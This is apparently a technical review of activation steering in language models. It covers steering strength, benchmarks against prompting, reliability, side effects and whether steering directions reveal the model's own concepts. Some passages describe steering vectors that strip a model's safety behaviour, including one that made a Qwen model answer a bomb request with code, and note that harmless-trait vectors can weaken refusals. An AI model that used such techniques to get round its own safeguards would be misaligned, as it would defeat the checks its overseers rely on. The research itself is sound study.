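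A researcher also has to choose which tokens to steer. Some researchers add the vector at every token, including those of the user's question. Others add it only at the most recent token each time the model writes a new one, which leaves most of the question unsteered. The choice of tokens seems to matter less than the choice of layer. Heyman and Vandeputte found no substantial difference between steering both the question and the reply and steering the reply alone.

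All these edits change the whole vector at the chosen place. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* that changing only a few of the vector's numbers can work better. They gave Llama 2 7B Chat yes-or-no questions, which it answered with 70.5% accuracy. Steering all 128 numbers of one attention head raised this to 73.7%, and steering only number 84 raised it to 74.5%. That number was the best of about 32 they tried in the head, so its higher score may be partly luck. In their example, increasing it made the answer "yes" more likely, and a general lean towards "yes" could also raise accuracy if "yes" is the right answer more often than "no".

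Their full method counts how often each number is higher in a good answer than in the matching bad one. It then selects at most 100 of the most consistent numbers in the whole model and scales each in proportion to its current value. Over five reasoning and arithmetic tasks, Gemma 2 9B averaged 78.2% without steering, 82.1% with the best method that steers whole vectors, and 84.0% with this one. Choosing the numbers at random gave only 79.1%, so the selection matters. Adding fixed amounts to the selected numbers instead of scaling them gave 82.1%, so steering fewer numbers is only part of the advantage.

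### What too much strength does

Steering a hidden state too strongly degrades the text. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains why using a simplified model and tests the predictions on eleven language models. As the steering strength α increases, most words related to the concept become more likely up to a peak, then less likely because a few words dominate. Unrelated words peak earlier, so there is a range of strengths where the concept is prominent and the model's word choice is still varied. At a strength of 200, the most likely next words included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" for a joy vector, and "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for a mathematics vector. Sometimes a full stop or a dash dominates instead, and the text degenerates into punctuation.

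When a very large multiple of v is added, the prompt has almost no effect on the output. With v = (1, 0), adding 300v to the hidden states (1, 2) and (5, −3) gives (301, 2) and (305, −3). After the model rescales them to a standard length, both are almost exactly (1, 0). Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that when the vector is added at every token of the prompt, the model's output approaches a fixed set of word probabilities that depends only on v as the multiple grows.

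Smaller strengths also raise the average loss on ordinary text. Near zero, the increase grows with the square of α, so doubling a small strength roughly quadruples the increase. Taimeskhanov and colleagues therefore suggest finding the strength at which the text starts to degenerate, then searching below it for the strength that expresses the concept most while keeping the loss within a set limit.

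Raj applied a similar rule, but used accuracy on three general benchmarks instead of the loss. To make strengths comparable between layers, Raj also reports the length of the added vector as a share of the hidden state's usual length. That share is 3 / 2.24, or 134%, in the addition example above. Raj used 20% when comparing layers. The rule was tested on 56 combinations of model, behaviour and steering direction. When it allowed accuracy to drop by one percentage point, the best permitted strength was zero in 32 of them. When it allowed three points, only one stayed at zero, and 40 of the other 55 both worked and stayed within the limit on new questions. Raj judged each drop by the pessimistic end of its 95% confidence interval, so noise alone could rule out a harmless strength under the stricter limit.

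### Steering as a change of belief

These rules still require a search, because they don't predict how much of a behaviour a given steering strength will produce. Bigelow and colleagues offer a formula to predict this. It treats the model as having a degree of belief in a concept, such as the idea that it should answer like a psychopath. Examples in the prompt count as evidence for the concept, and steering changes the prior, the belief before any evidence.

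If p is the probability of an answer that fits the concept, the log odds are ln[p / (1 − p)], and the formula is

log odds = b + aα + γN^(1 − δ)

N is the number of examples in the prompt, and b is the starting point without examples or steering. a sets how much steering counts, γ sets how much examples count, and δ makes each further example count for less. If b = −4 and a = 2, steering strengths of 0, 1, 2 and 3 without examples give probabilities of 2%, 12%, 50% and 88%. The probability follows an S-shaped curve as steering strength increases, changing little at first, then rising rapidly, then levelling off.

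The formula adds the effects of steering and examples, so one can replace the other. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, the model needs 64 examples to reach 50% without steering, 16 at a steering strength of 1, and 144 at a strength of −1. Near the threshold, a small change in steering strength or the number of examples can flip the model's usual answer.

The researchers tested the formula on Llama 3.1 8B with five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. After up to 128 examples of answers that matched the persona, the model answered yes-or-no questions about whether it would make certain statements. The researchers fitted the four constants on some steering strengths and predicted the average answers at the others. The correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.98 for the average answers and 0.97 for the number of examples needed to reach 50%.

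That is a very good fit for a formula with four constants, but it doesn't show that the model has beliefs. The S-curve also follows from simple arithmetic. In the earlier toy model that chose between "yes" and "no", adding αv changes the score in proportion to α, and the logistic function turns that change into an S-curve. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived an S-curve for concepts without mentioning belief. The more distinctive prediction is that the effects of steering and examples add up, and the data support it for one-word answers. Longer replies may be different. The formula gives every input the same shift in log odds, whereas Hsu and colleagues got much better results on arithmetic by varying the steering strength from token to token.

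The formula also holds only over a limited range of steering strengths. The S-curve held between −3 and 3 for psychopathy and the other two dark traits, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two nihilistic personas. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that stronger steering pushes the hidden states outside the region where the model represents the concept. In some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect on the answers at any strength.

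## How reliably steering works and what it damages

The simplest way to change how a language model writes is to prompt it, and the usual alternative when prompting fails is fine-tuning. Steering is worth using only if it works better than these in some situation or does less harm. Early papers tested too few methods, on tasks too narrow, to show whether it does. In January 2025, Wu and colleagues released AxBench, which compares steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning on hundreds of concepts.

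### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

AxBench measures how well a method can work a given concept into replies to unrelated requests. The concepts are labels of sparse autoencoder features, 500 for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. Each concept comes with 144 training replies, of which 72 contain the concept and were written by GPT-4o-mini, and 72 are ordinary replies from the Gemma model. AxBench compares steering with a prompt containing an instruction that another language model writes for the concept.

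Each method then has to steer ten new replies per concept. For the steering methods, the researchers tried 14 strengths, picked the best one on five of the requests and scored it on the other five. A judge model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for how well it included the concept (c), how relevant it was to the request (r) and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

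score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

If any of the three ratings is 0, the overall score is 0. A reply rated 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5, while one that repeats the concept but ignores the request is rated 2, 0 and 2, so it scores 0.

The table gives the average steering score over both models and both layers. The last column covers a separate test, in which the method had to detect the concept in existing text. It shows the chance that the method assigns a higher value to a text with the concept than to one without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

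| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Representation fine-tuning | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (2B only, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction, trained to steer and detect) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Vector trained by gradient descent | 0.026 | 0.912 |

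Representation fine-tuning did as well as prompting on the 2B model. On the 9B model, prompting scored higher (1.07 versus 0.77), probably because the larger model is better at following instructions.

A reply scores zero if the concept is missing, the text has nothing to do with the request, or the language is broken. Otherwise it scores at least 1. Replies steered with a difference in means averaged 0.239, so at least 76% of them scored zero. For prompting, the same calculation gives at least 11%.

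Detection and steering scores are also only weakly related. The linear probe was among the best methods at detection but among the worst at steering. Wu and colleagues also chose sparse autoencoder features by how well the features detected the concept, instead of by their labels. This raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

### What later methods changed

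The score of 0.026 for trained vectors was far too low. In their later work on RePS, Wu and colleagues again trained a single vector to make the steered replies more likely, but they varied the steering strength at random during training and tried 72 hyperparameter combinations for each method. The vector averaged 0.65 in the same four settings, and RePS averaged 0.72. Heyman and Vandeputte also trained a constant vector, which scored 0.50 and 0.63 at layer 20 of the two models, where the original vectors had scored 0.00 and 0.02. The original ranking therefore depended heavily on how well the researchers had trained each method.

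On Gemma 3 27B, prompting still scored higher than the RePS vector, 1.55 to 1.27. Two other methods have since outscored prompting, at least at layer 20 of the Gemma 2 models, where prompting scored 0.731 on the 2B model and 1.075 on the 9B. HyperSteer, a 2025 system in which one network produces a vector from a written description of the concept, scored 0.742 and 1.091. The Heyman and Vandeputte method that imitates a prompt at every layer scored 0.871 and 1.120. On the 2B model, its replies contained more of the concept than prompted replies did but were noticeably less relevant to the request.

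Sparse autoencoders also steered better with better labels. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features of Gemma 2 9B to the tags users had put on posts at Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. With these tags as labels, features steered almost as well as LoRA, though not as well as prompts. But the researchers kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, after removing features that seemed unlikely to steer. A user with a particular concept in mind may find no feature that matches it well.

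AxBench also tests an unusual kind of steering, because its concepts can be as specific as "terms related to multi-layer structures or systems". Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give this example in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* and wrote their own list of concepts instead. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) likewise criticises AxBench's concepts as often too fine-grained and not organised by subject or level of detail. Wu and colleagues had themselves warned that the labels lean towards individual tokens and miss higher-level ideas.

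Steering does better against prompting when the target is a trait. Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer method scored 84 out of 100 for evil, sycophancy and hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B, while the prompt scored 72 at equal coherence. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) introduced a method that steers within a small set of directions. The method beat prompting on truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models tested, but prompting did better on AxBench.

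Users can also tell the model to ignore a prompt, which they can't do with a vector. Wu and colleagues tested this with 20 rules about what a reply must not contain. They either put the rule in a prompt or steered against the forbidden behaviour, then had the user try to override the rule. Scores again ran from 0 to 2. On Gemma 3 12B, the prompt scored 0.43 when it came before the user's message and 0.17 when it came after, while the RePS vector scored 0.87. The prompts did even worse on the 27B model, which follows instructions better, including the user's instruction to break the rule. In a separate test on AxBench concepts, where nobody tried to override the prompt, the prompt suppressed the concept better than the vector did, scoring 1.30 against 1.04 on the 12B model.

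Steering can also be combined with prompting. In Heyman and Vandeputte's test of formatting instructions, Mistral 7B followed 62% of the instructions when they were only in the prompt and 86% when steering was added at one layer, though coherence fell from 82 to 76. On Gemma 2 9B, adding steering to the prompt raised the rate from 86% to 93% with almost no loss of coherence.

### From one model to another

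Most of these results come from a few small models, and other models may respond differently. Researchers have tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The original papers had tested each method on only a handful. In the wider tests, many models did not improve, and some got worse.

One of the three methods, DoLa, chooses the next token by comparing the probabilities computed from the last layer with those computed from an earlier one, and doesn't change any hidden states. The other two, function vectors and task vectors, do change them. Both take a vector from a prompt that contains worked examples of a task, such as words with their antonyms, and insert it while the model reads a prompt without examples. These failures show that success on two or three models is poor evidence that a method will work on the next one, but they don't prove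 that vectors for traits such as sycophancy are equally fragile, because none of the three methods uses one.

A steering method that works on several models may need different settings for each. Fan and colleagues steered Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B with vectors from linear probes. The useful strengths for Llama were less than a twentieth of those for the other two. On Qwen and Gemma, the probe vectors needed strengths about 20 times larger than difference-in-means vectors did.

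The amount of training data matters too. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompts and fine-tuning, on the two Gemma 2 models. In one test, they built each vector from 24 labelled examples per concept and repeated this with five different selections of examples. The difference in means raised the AxBench score by an average of only 0.03 on the 2B model and 0.21 on the 9B model, while Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer method raised it by 0.63 and 0.91. For the average concept, the all-layer method's gain on the 2B model had a standard deviation of 0.12 across the five selections, so a user with little data could get a noticeably better or worse vector by luck.

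### When an average hides reversals

All these scores are averages over many inputs. In 2024, Tan and colleagues measured the effect on each input separately. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) summarises their findings. Vectors that worked on average often had little effect on individual inputs, or the opposite of the intended effect. Some behaviours could not be steered at all, and changes to the prompt could make a vector less effective.

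An average can hide this completely. The following table gives invented probabilities of a sycophantic answer to five questions, before and after adding a vector meant to increase sycophancy.

| Invented example | Without steering | With steering | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 20% | 70% | +50 |
| Question 2 | 30% | 75% | +45 |
| Question 3 | 40% | 50% | +10 |
| Question 4 | 60% | 45% | −15 |
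| Question 5 | 55% | 35% | −20 |
| Average | 41% | 55% | +14 |

The average rises by 14 points because large gains on the first two of the five questions outweigh losses on the last two, where the vector makes the model less sycophantic. A vector that raised every answer by 14 points would have the same average and be far more useful. This unevenness matters most when a developer steers to suppress something harmful, because the vector may encourage it on some inputs. A report on a steering vector should therefore give the share of inputs on which the behaviour moved the wrong way, as well as the average.

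Reversals could not occur in the earlier "yes" or "no" toy model or under the belief formula of Bigelow and colleagues, because in both a given vector has the same effect on the log odds for every input. Since reversals do occur in real models, the later layers must be turning the same added vector into different changes for different inputs.

In a thesis, Braun examined whether the examples used to build a steering vector explain why steering is unreliable. Braun tested contrastive activation addition on Llama 2 7B Chat, using vectors built from seven types of prompt and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Vectors from all seven types moved the answers in the intended direction on average, but the effect varied widely between inputs and was often reversed. No type was clearly the best. The seven vectors for a behaviour often pointed in different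 directions, yet a behaviour that was hard to steer with one tended to be hard to steer with the others. Rewording the prompts is therefore unlikely to make a hard-to-steer behaviour easier to steer.

### Two geometric predictors of reliability

Two properties of the training examples predicted which behaviours Braun could steer reliably. Both can be calculated before anyone steers the model.

The first predictor of reliable steering is how well the examples agree on a direction. Agreement is high when the difference from each prompt pair has a high cosine similarity with the average difference, which is the steering vector. Suppose two pairs give the differences (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5). Their average is (2, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with it. For another behaviour, the differences (2, 4) and (2, −4) have the same average, but their cosine similarities with it are only 0.45.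 The two steering vectors are identical, so the vectors alone don't show that the first summarises its examples much better. Braun found that higher agreement was a statistically significant predictor of more reliable steering.

The other predictor is how well the steering direction separates the examples with the behaviour from those without it. Project every hidden state on the direction and compare the two groups. A standard measure is the discriminability index:

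d′ = (average projection with the behaviour − average without it) / standard deviation within the groups

If the averages are 3 and 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, d′ is 4. If the groups are bell-shaped, a cut-off halfway between the averages puts about 2% of the hidden states on the wrong side. If the standard deviation is 2, d′ is 1 and the share on the wrong side rises to 31%. Steering was more reliable for the behaviours whose groups were better separated.

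Both predictors rank whole behaviours, so a researcher can use them to identify vectors that are likely to be unreliable, but not to predict which inputs a vector will steer in the wrong direction. The evidence for them also comes from one method on one model released in 2023. On AxBench, differences in means separated texts with and without a concept almost perfectly, with a score of 0.942, but still steered badly. Separation is therefore more useful for rejecting vectors than for deciding which to trust. Braun's explanation for unreliable steering is that a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents some behaviours.

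### Predicting the outcome from the first few tokens

Fan and colleagues tried to predict the outcome of steering for each reply. They wrote 150 concepts, from using emojis to answering like a caring peer, and steered their three models on 50 requests at many strengths, which produced 1.4 million replies. GPT-5-nano labelled each reply as understeered (the concept was missing), successful (the reply contained the concept and answered the request coherently) or oversteered (the reply had stopped making sense as an answer). Its labels agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample of 600.

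Averaged over all strengths, steering with differences in means succeeded in only 19% of cases on Qwen, 22% on Gemma and 16% on Llama. These averages include strengths that were obviously too low or too high, so careful tuning would do better. But the range of strengths that worked differed a lot between concepts, and for some it was very narrow. Concepts about the surface of the text, such as capitals and emojis, were the hardest to steer. On Gemma, the success rate was 12% for these concepts, compared with 30% for features of the discussion, such as asking a clarifying question, and 27% for personas and topics.

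To predict the outcome, the researchers let the steered model write only six tokens. They then ran the same tokens through the model without steering and compared the hidden states at several layers. Since the text was identical, any difference came from the steering vector. They calculated quantities such as the cosine between the steered state and the vector, and the length and direction of the change. A classifier made of many small decision trees predicted one of the three outcomes from these quantities, the steering strength and the length of the vector.

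They measured accuracy with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes. Each F1 score combines the share of an outcome's cases that the classifier finds with the share of its predictions of that outcome that are right. A perfect classifier scores 1. For difference-in-means vectors, the classifier scored about 0.80 on new combinations of familiar concepts and requests, and 0.72 on 30 concepts it had never seen. For probe vectors, it scored between 0.65 and 0.74.

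The classifier did best on oversteered replies, detecting 87% to 93% of them. It did worst on successful replies, and mislabelled 20% to 37% of them as understeered. Some of its accuracy probably comes from being given the steering strength, since very strong steering nearly always ruins a reply. It also can't identify reversals, where a reply contains less of the concept than before, because these count as understeered along with replies that haven't changed.

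The classifier is still useful for choosing a strength. Fan and colleagues used it to rank all the available strengths for each request, then generated full replies for up to 20 of them and stopped at the first success. This achieved about 98% of the success rate of trying every strength, while generating about 11% as many tokens. A judge still has to check each full reply, so the method reduces the computation needed for the search but doesn't make it safe to use a steering vector unchecked.

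### Damage to other abilities

AxBench checks only whether a steered reply is relevant and fluent. Yang and colleagues also measured how steering affects abilities unrelated to the concept. Their eleven measures included general knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, truthfulness, social bias, how often the model complied with harmful requests, and how often it refused harmless ones. They expressed each loss as a share of the measure's full range and averaged the results.

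By this average, the 9B model lost 12 percentage points under Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer method, while the presence of the concept rose by 1.30 on the scale from 0 to 2. The 2B model lost 11 points, and the presence of the concept rose by 1.20. No steering method achieved more of the concept than a tailored prompt without also doing more damage. The damage generally grew with the steering strength.

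The table gives results for individual methods on Gemma 2 9B, for 50 concepts and requests in English. All three columns compare the steered model with the unsteered one, in points on AxBench's scale from 0 to 2. For the steering methods, the researchers used the strength that gave the best overall score.

| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tailored to the concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
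| Fixed one-sentence prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| Prompt imitation, all layers | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Prompt imitation, one layer | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| RePS | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| HyperSteer | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| ReFT-r1 | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| Representation fine-tuning | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Linear probe | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
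| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The tailored prompt does by far the least damage. Steering with the difference in means or the sparse autoencoder feature lowers the relevance and fluency scores by more points combined than it raises the concept score. But the fixed prompt, which tells the model to bring in the concept even if the result makes no sense, lowers relevance more than most of the steering methods do.

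Small differences in the table mean little, because the scores come from a judge model. When Wu and colleagues checked the AxBench judge against five people, its ratings correlated with theirs at 0.58, about the same as the people's ratings correlated with each other (0.57).

Some methods that looked promising on other tasks did almost nothing here. The method of Feng and colleagues, which had helped with reasoning and arithmetic, did not change the presence of the concept on either model. A method that rotates the hidden state towards the concept gained only 0.03 on the 9B model. Neither result disproves the original findings, because raising a model's accuracy on questions with a few possible answers is a different task from getting a topic into free text. But success at one of these tasks is only weak evidence that a method will succeed at the other.

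The average loss arbitrarily gives a drop in mathematics the same weight as a drop in fluency or a rise in social bias. Yang and colleagues therefore recalculated it with a million random sets of weights for the eleven measures. On the 9B model, some steering method produced more of the concept than the tailored prompt and did less damage in only 0.08% of cases. This rose to about 8% when they drew weights that favoured just a few measures. Someone who cares mostly about one ability might therefore find a steering method that beats the prompt on both counts, but for most purposes the prompt does less damage. Steering is still an option for users who want more of a concept than the prompt delivers and can accept the extra damage.

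The damage also depends on the language of the request. Yang and colleagues built their vectors from English examples, then tested them on the same requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the 2B model, the difference-in-means vector added as much of the concept in these languages as in English (0.31 points), but relevance fell by 0.61 instead of 0.27, and fluency by 0.58 instead of 0.26. Of the 13 methods that worked reasonably well in English on this model, 11 lost more relevance in the other languages. A developer who tests a vector only in English could therefore miss most of the harm it does to people who write in other languages.

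Steering the 2B model with small positive strengths of some vectors slightly raised its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Reversing the direction removed the gains or turned them into losses, so the gains probably came from something connected with the concept itself rather than from any small disturbance. Such connections can also let vectors for harmless traits weaken a model's safety behaviour.

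## What a steering direction does and does not reveal

A vector that makes a model more sycophantic when added may not be the model's own representation of sycophancy. This matters when researchers use steering vectors to explain behaviour that nobody steered, either by measuring how strongly a vector is present in a troubling answer or by searching the training data for examples that would increase it. Both methods depend on the vector being the model's own representation. If it only happens to push the model towards flattery, they reveal little about where the flattery came from.

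### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is that models represent concepts as directions in the space of hidden states. Hewitt quotes a 2024 version by Chris Olah of Anthropic, which has two parts. The first, composition as addition, is that the model represents two concepts together by adding their vectors, so informal feedback is the sum of the vectors for feedback and informality. The second, intensity as scaling, is that a concept's vector is longer when the concept is stronger or the model's confidence in it is higher. If feedback is (1, 0) and informality is (0, 1), a text that is plainly feedback but only slightly informal might have the hidden state (3, 0.5).

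The best evidence for the hypothesis is that methods built on it often work. Adding a vector relies on the first part, multiplying it by a steering strength relies on the second, and the behaviour often changes as intended. Linear probes also detect many concepts almost perfectly. Braun lists truthfulness, refusal and sentiment among the concepts for which researchers have reported a linear direction.

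However, success at detection and success at steering support different claims. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) formally defines "linear representation" in two ways. The first concerns the vectors that stand for output words, and is provably connected to linear probing. The second concerns the vectors the model computes from its context, and is connected to steering.

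*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) makes a related distinction between storing features and reading them back. A model may store features by adding their directions even if a linear probe can't recover each one. For example, if three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), a hidden state that contains only the third has projections of 0.6 and 0.8 on the first two, although neither is present. A nonlinear decoder could still work out that a single feature explains the state. If only k of m features are active at once, the number of dimensions such a decoder needs grows as k log(m/k), which is about 115 times a constant for 10 active features out of a million. A hidden state can therefore hold far more concepts than it has dimensions, but a sizeable projection on a direction doesn't prove that its concept is present.

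Moving hidden states between models has provided recent evidence for simple geometry. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) took one model's hidden state at the word "France", rotated it, multiplied it by a fixed number, and substituted it for another model's hidden state at "Germany". The second model then completed "The capital of Germany is" with "Paris". Across 12 models from eight families, the median success rate was 41%, compared with 55% when the replacement came from the same model. More flexible conversions rarely did better. Because a rotation preserves angles, its success suggests that separately trained models arrange facts in similar ways. But the experiment moved whole hidden states, so it doesn't show that any single direction stands for a concept.

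### Some concepts or all of them

The hypothesis has a weak form, in which some concepts are directions, and a strong form, in which all of them are. Hewitt credits this distinction to Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Evidence from probes and steering supports the weak form. Generalizing from that evidence to every concept is risky, because researchers tend to publish the concepts for which they found a direction.

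The days of the week are a problem for the strong form. *Manifold steering*, from Goodfire, a company that studies how models work inside, describes seven clusters of hidden states arranged in a circle, one for each day. If Monday is at (1, 0) and the days are evenly spaced, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78), and the step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). If "one day later" were a direction, adding the same step to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), would give Friday. Instead it gives (−1.28, 1.21), which lies outside the circle at an angle between Wednesday and Thursday. Two projections are still enough to tell which day a hidden state represents, and Hewitt accepts that linear methods can read such circles, but steering around one requires a curved path.

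*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) proposes that a concept has a central axis and a plane perpendicular to it, and that only one sector of the plane is sensitive to steering. Unlike a single direction shared by all inputs, this would explain why the same vector works on one input and fails on the next.

### Hewitt's two counterexamples

In November 2026, Hewitt published two experiments that contradict the idea that every direction has one meaning, which circular representations alone do not rule out. The experiments used common language models and ordinary steering goals, such as making a reply negative in tone. In both, gradient descent trained the steering vectors to make the desired replies more likely, with a penalty for changing the model's output too much.

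The first experiment produced one direction that steers for a different task at each of four strengths, and not for the other three tasks. Under intensity as scaling, a greater strength should instead produce more of the same concept. In the second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that steer for different tasks. Their sum steers for a third, unrelated task, whereas under composition as addition it should produce a mixture of the first two.

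Both results can occur in an ordinary transformer. Hewitt's earlier note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, explains why a transformer's response to steering isn't additive even though its structure is. A late hidden state is the sum of everything the layers have added, but adding a vector at a middle layer changes the input to all the later layers, and therefore what they add. Their feed-forward networks and rescaling steps are not linear, so doubling the vector need not double the change.

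Feed-forward networks combine many simple functions such as max(0, x), which is zero for negative inputs and rises in a straight line after that. A few of these are enough to reproduce both effects in two dimensions. For the first, let the scores for two tasks depend on the first number of the hidden state, x:

task A = max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2)

task B = max(0, x − 2) − 2 max(0, x − 3) + max(0, x − 4)

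Starting from (0, 0), adding the direction (1, 0) at strength 1 gives task A a score of 1 and task B a score of 0. At strength 3, the scores are reversed. For the second effect, let three scores depend on both numbers, x and y:

| Vector added | Task 1: max(0, x − y) | Task 2: max(0, y − x) | Task 3: max(0, x + y − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Their sum, (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

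Anyone who tested only the first two vectors would not learn about task 3. A developer who has checked a vector at one strength should therefore check it again before using it at a different strength, and combining two vectors may be unsafe even if each is safe alone.

The experiments prove that such vectors exist, which refutes the claim that every direction that steers has a fixed meaning. They do not refute the weak form, as Hewitt says, or show how common such vectors are. The belief formula of Bigelow and colleagues fits well, which suggests that some vectors do scale as expected within a limited range of strengths.

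### Whether trained vectors are a fair test

One objection is that gradient descent can find vectors unlike anything the model produces by itself. Strange behaviour from such a vector would then be weak evidence about the model's own concepts, though a difference in means or a sparse autoencoder might still capture them.

Hewitt anticipates this objection but sees no reason to call averaged vectors more natural than trained ones. He argues that averages in high-dimensional spaces are also odd, and that trained vectors steer better with fewer side effects. He invites anyone who disagrees to define naturalness precisely and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples.

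The point about steering quality is the weaker part of this reply, since a vector could steer well because the search for it could leave the region of hidden states that ordinary text produces. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation* (2025) proves that the mean of differences is the best single vector for moving the hidden states of negative examples towards those of positive ones, which suggests where a definition might start. A difference in means therefore moves hidden states towards ones the model produces by itself, at least on average. This is a different goal from changing the text as much as possible, so the theorem is compatible with Hewitt's claim that trained vectors steer better.

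Even so, the counterexamples can still apply to differences in means. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that concept words rise and then fall as steering strength increases, so scaling the direction scales the concept's intensity only within a limited range of strengths. Hewitt also cites two studies in which steering for several concepts at once was hard to make robust.

### Different vectors with the same effect

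Venkatesh and Kurapath argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that even if every concept were a direction, steering might not identify the right one. If a small change to the hidden state along some vector n doesn't affect the output, then the steering vectors v and v + n have the same effect, and steering can't show which of them the model uses.

Suppose a model's output score is the first number of its hidden state. Adding either v = (2, 0) or v + n = (2, 5) to the hidden state raises the score by 2, although the cosine between the two vectors is only 0.37. If n is (0, 20) instead of (0, 5), the cosine falls to 0.10, but the score still rises by 2.

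In a real model, this holds only approximately and for small changes. Suppose the score is x + 0.01y² and the hidden state starts at (1, 0), where a tiny change in y has almost no effect. At a steering strength of 1, v adds 2 to the score and n = (0, 5) adds 0.25. At a strength of 10, v adds 20 and n adds 25. The set of ignored directions can also change from prompt to prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may affect another. Later layers may not ignore any direction completely, because a model computes many more output scores than a hidden state has numbers.

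Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-3B, using difference-in-means vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They added a random perpendicular vector to each and compared the replies on 100 new prompts. They measured the change in the trait with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. Over ten random vectors, Cohen's d averaged 0.12 on Llama and 0.13 on Qwen.

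These numbers are weak evidence. The random vectors had a length of 1, whatever the length of v. If v had a length of 10, its cosine with the altered vector would be 0.995, and almost any theory would predict the same behaviour from both. In a later test with new topics and genres, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the original kind of prompt. The paper attributes this to variable classifier scores, but d is calculated by dividing by the spread of the scores, so a wider spread alone would lower d.

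An appendix gives a fairer comparison, with the perpendicular vector as long as v. Adding it changed the scores for the next token by 54% to 105% as much as adding v did. The scores would hardly have changed if later layers did not respond to it. A random direction is therefore a poor candidate for n, although the traits may be less sensitive to such a direction than the full set of scores is.

The team also compared each difference in means with the direction along which the hidden states varied most. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their effects on the trait differed by at most 0.25. This test measures the difference between two effects, not their size, so two vectors that both failed to change the trait would pass it.

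The blog post *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* gives stronger evidence that many vectors can produce the same behaviour. It starts with a vector that made a small Qwen model answer in code, even when asked how to build a bomb. It then trains new vectors to reproduce the first one's effect on later hidden states, and forces each to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. It found 1,558 coding vectors in a space of 2,048 dimensions.

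The perpendicular vectors may still share a component. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but both contain (1, 0), which is also their average. If 1,558 perpendicular vectors share one direction equally, each can have a cosine of at most 0.025 with it, but a vector of length 100 could still extend 2.5 along it. In a follow-up, *The result of averaging the first 20 generated orthogonal vectors*, averages of the coding vectors also produced code when scaled up to make up for the length lost in averaging, which fits this explanation. Scaled averages of vectors that removed the model's safety behaviour sometimes produced stories instead, so a shared direction may not explain every case. Braun's vectors from different prompts, which pointed in different directions but steered about equally well, could also share a component.

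### Tests that go beyond steering

A successful steering experiment shows that adding a particular vector, at a particular layer and strength, is enough to change a behaviour on inputs like those tested. None of the objections above undermines this conclusion. But the experiment does not show whether the model relies on that vector when nobody is steering it.

One way to test a steering direction is to remove it from the hidden state. In the first toy model, where the score is the first number, the hidden state (3, 1) has a score of 3. Removing the direction of v = (2, 0) leaves (0, 1) and a score of 0. Removing the direction of v + n = (2, 5) leaves (2.24, −0.90) and a score of 2.24. The two vectors steer identically, but only the first accounts for the score. A real model may have another way to produce the same behaviour, so a direction isn't ruled out if the behaviour persists after its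 removal.

Projecting hidden states from unsteered text onto the direction provides separate evidence. If a vector represents the behaviour, the projection should be higher when the behaviour appears without steering, and removing the vector should weaken the behaviour. The hidden state (0, 2) has a score of 0, but its projection on (2, 5) is 1.86, almost as large as the 2.04 for (3, 1). On v, the projections of these two states are 0 and 3.

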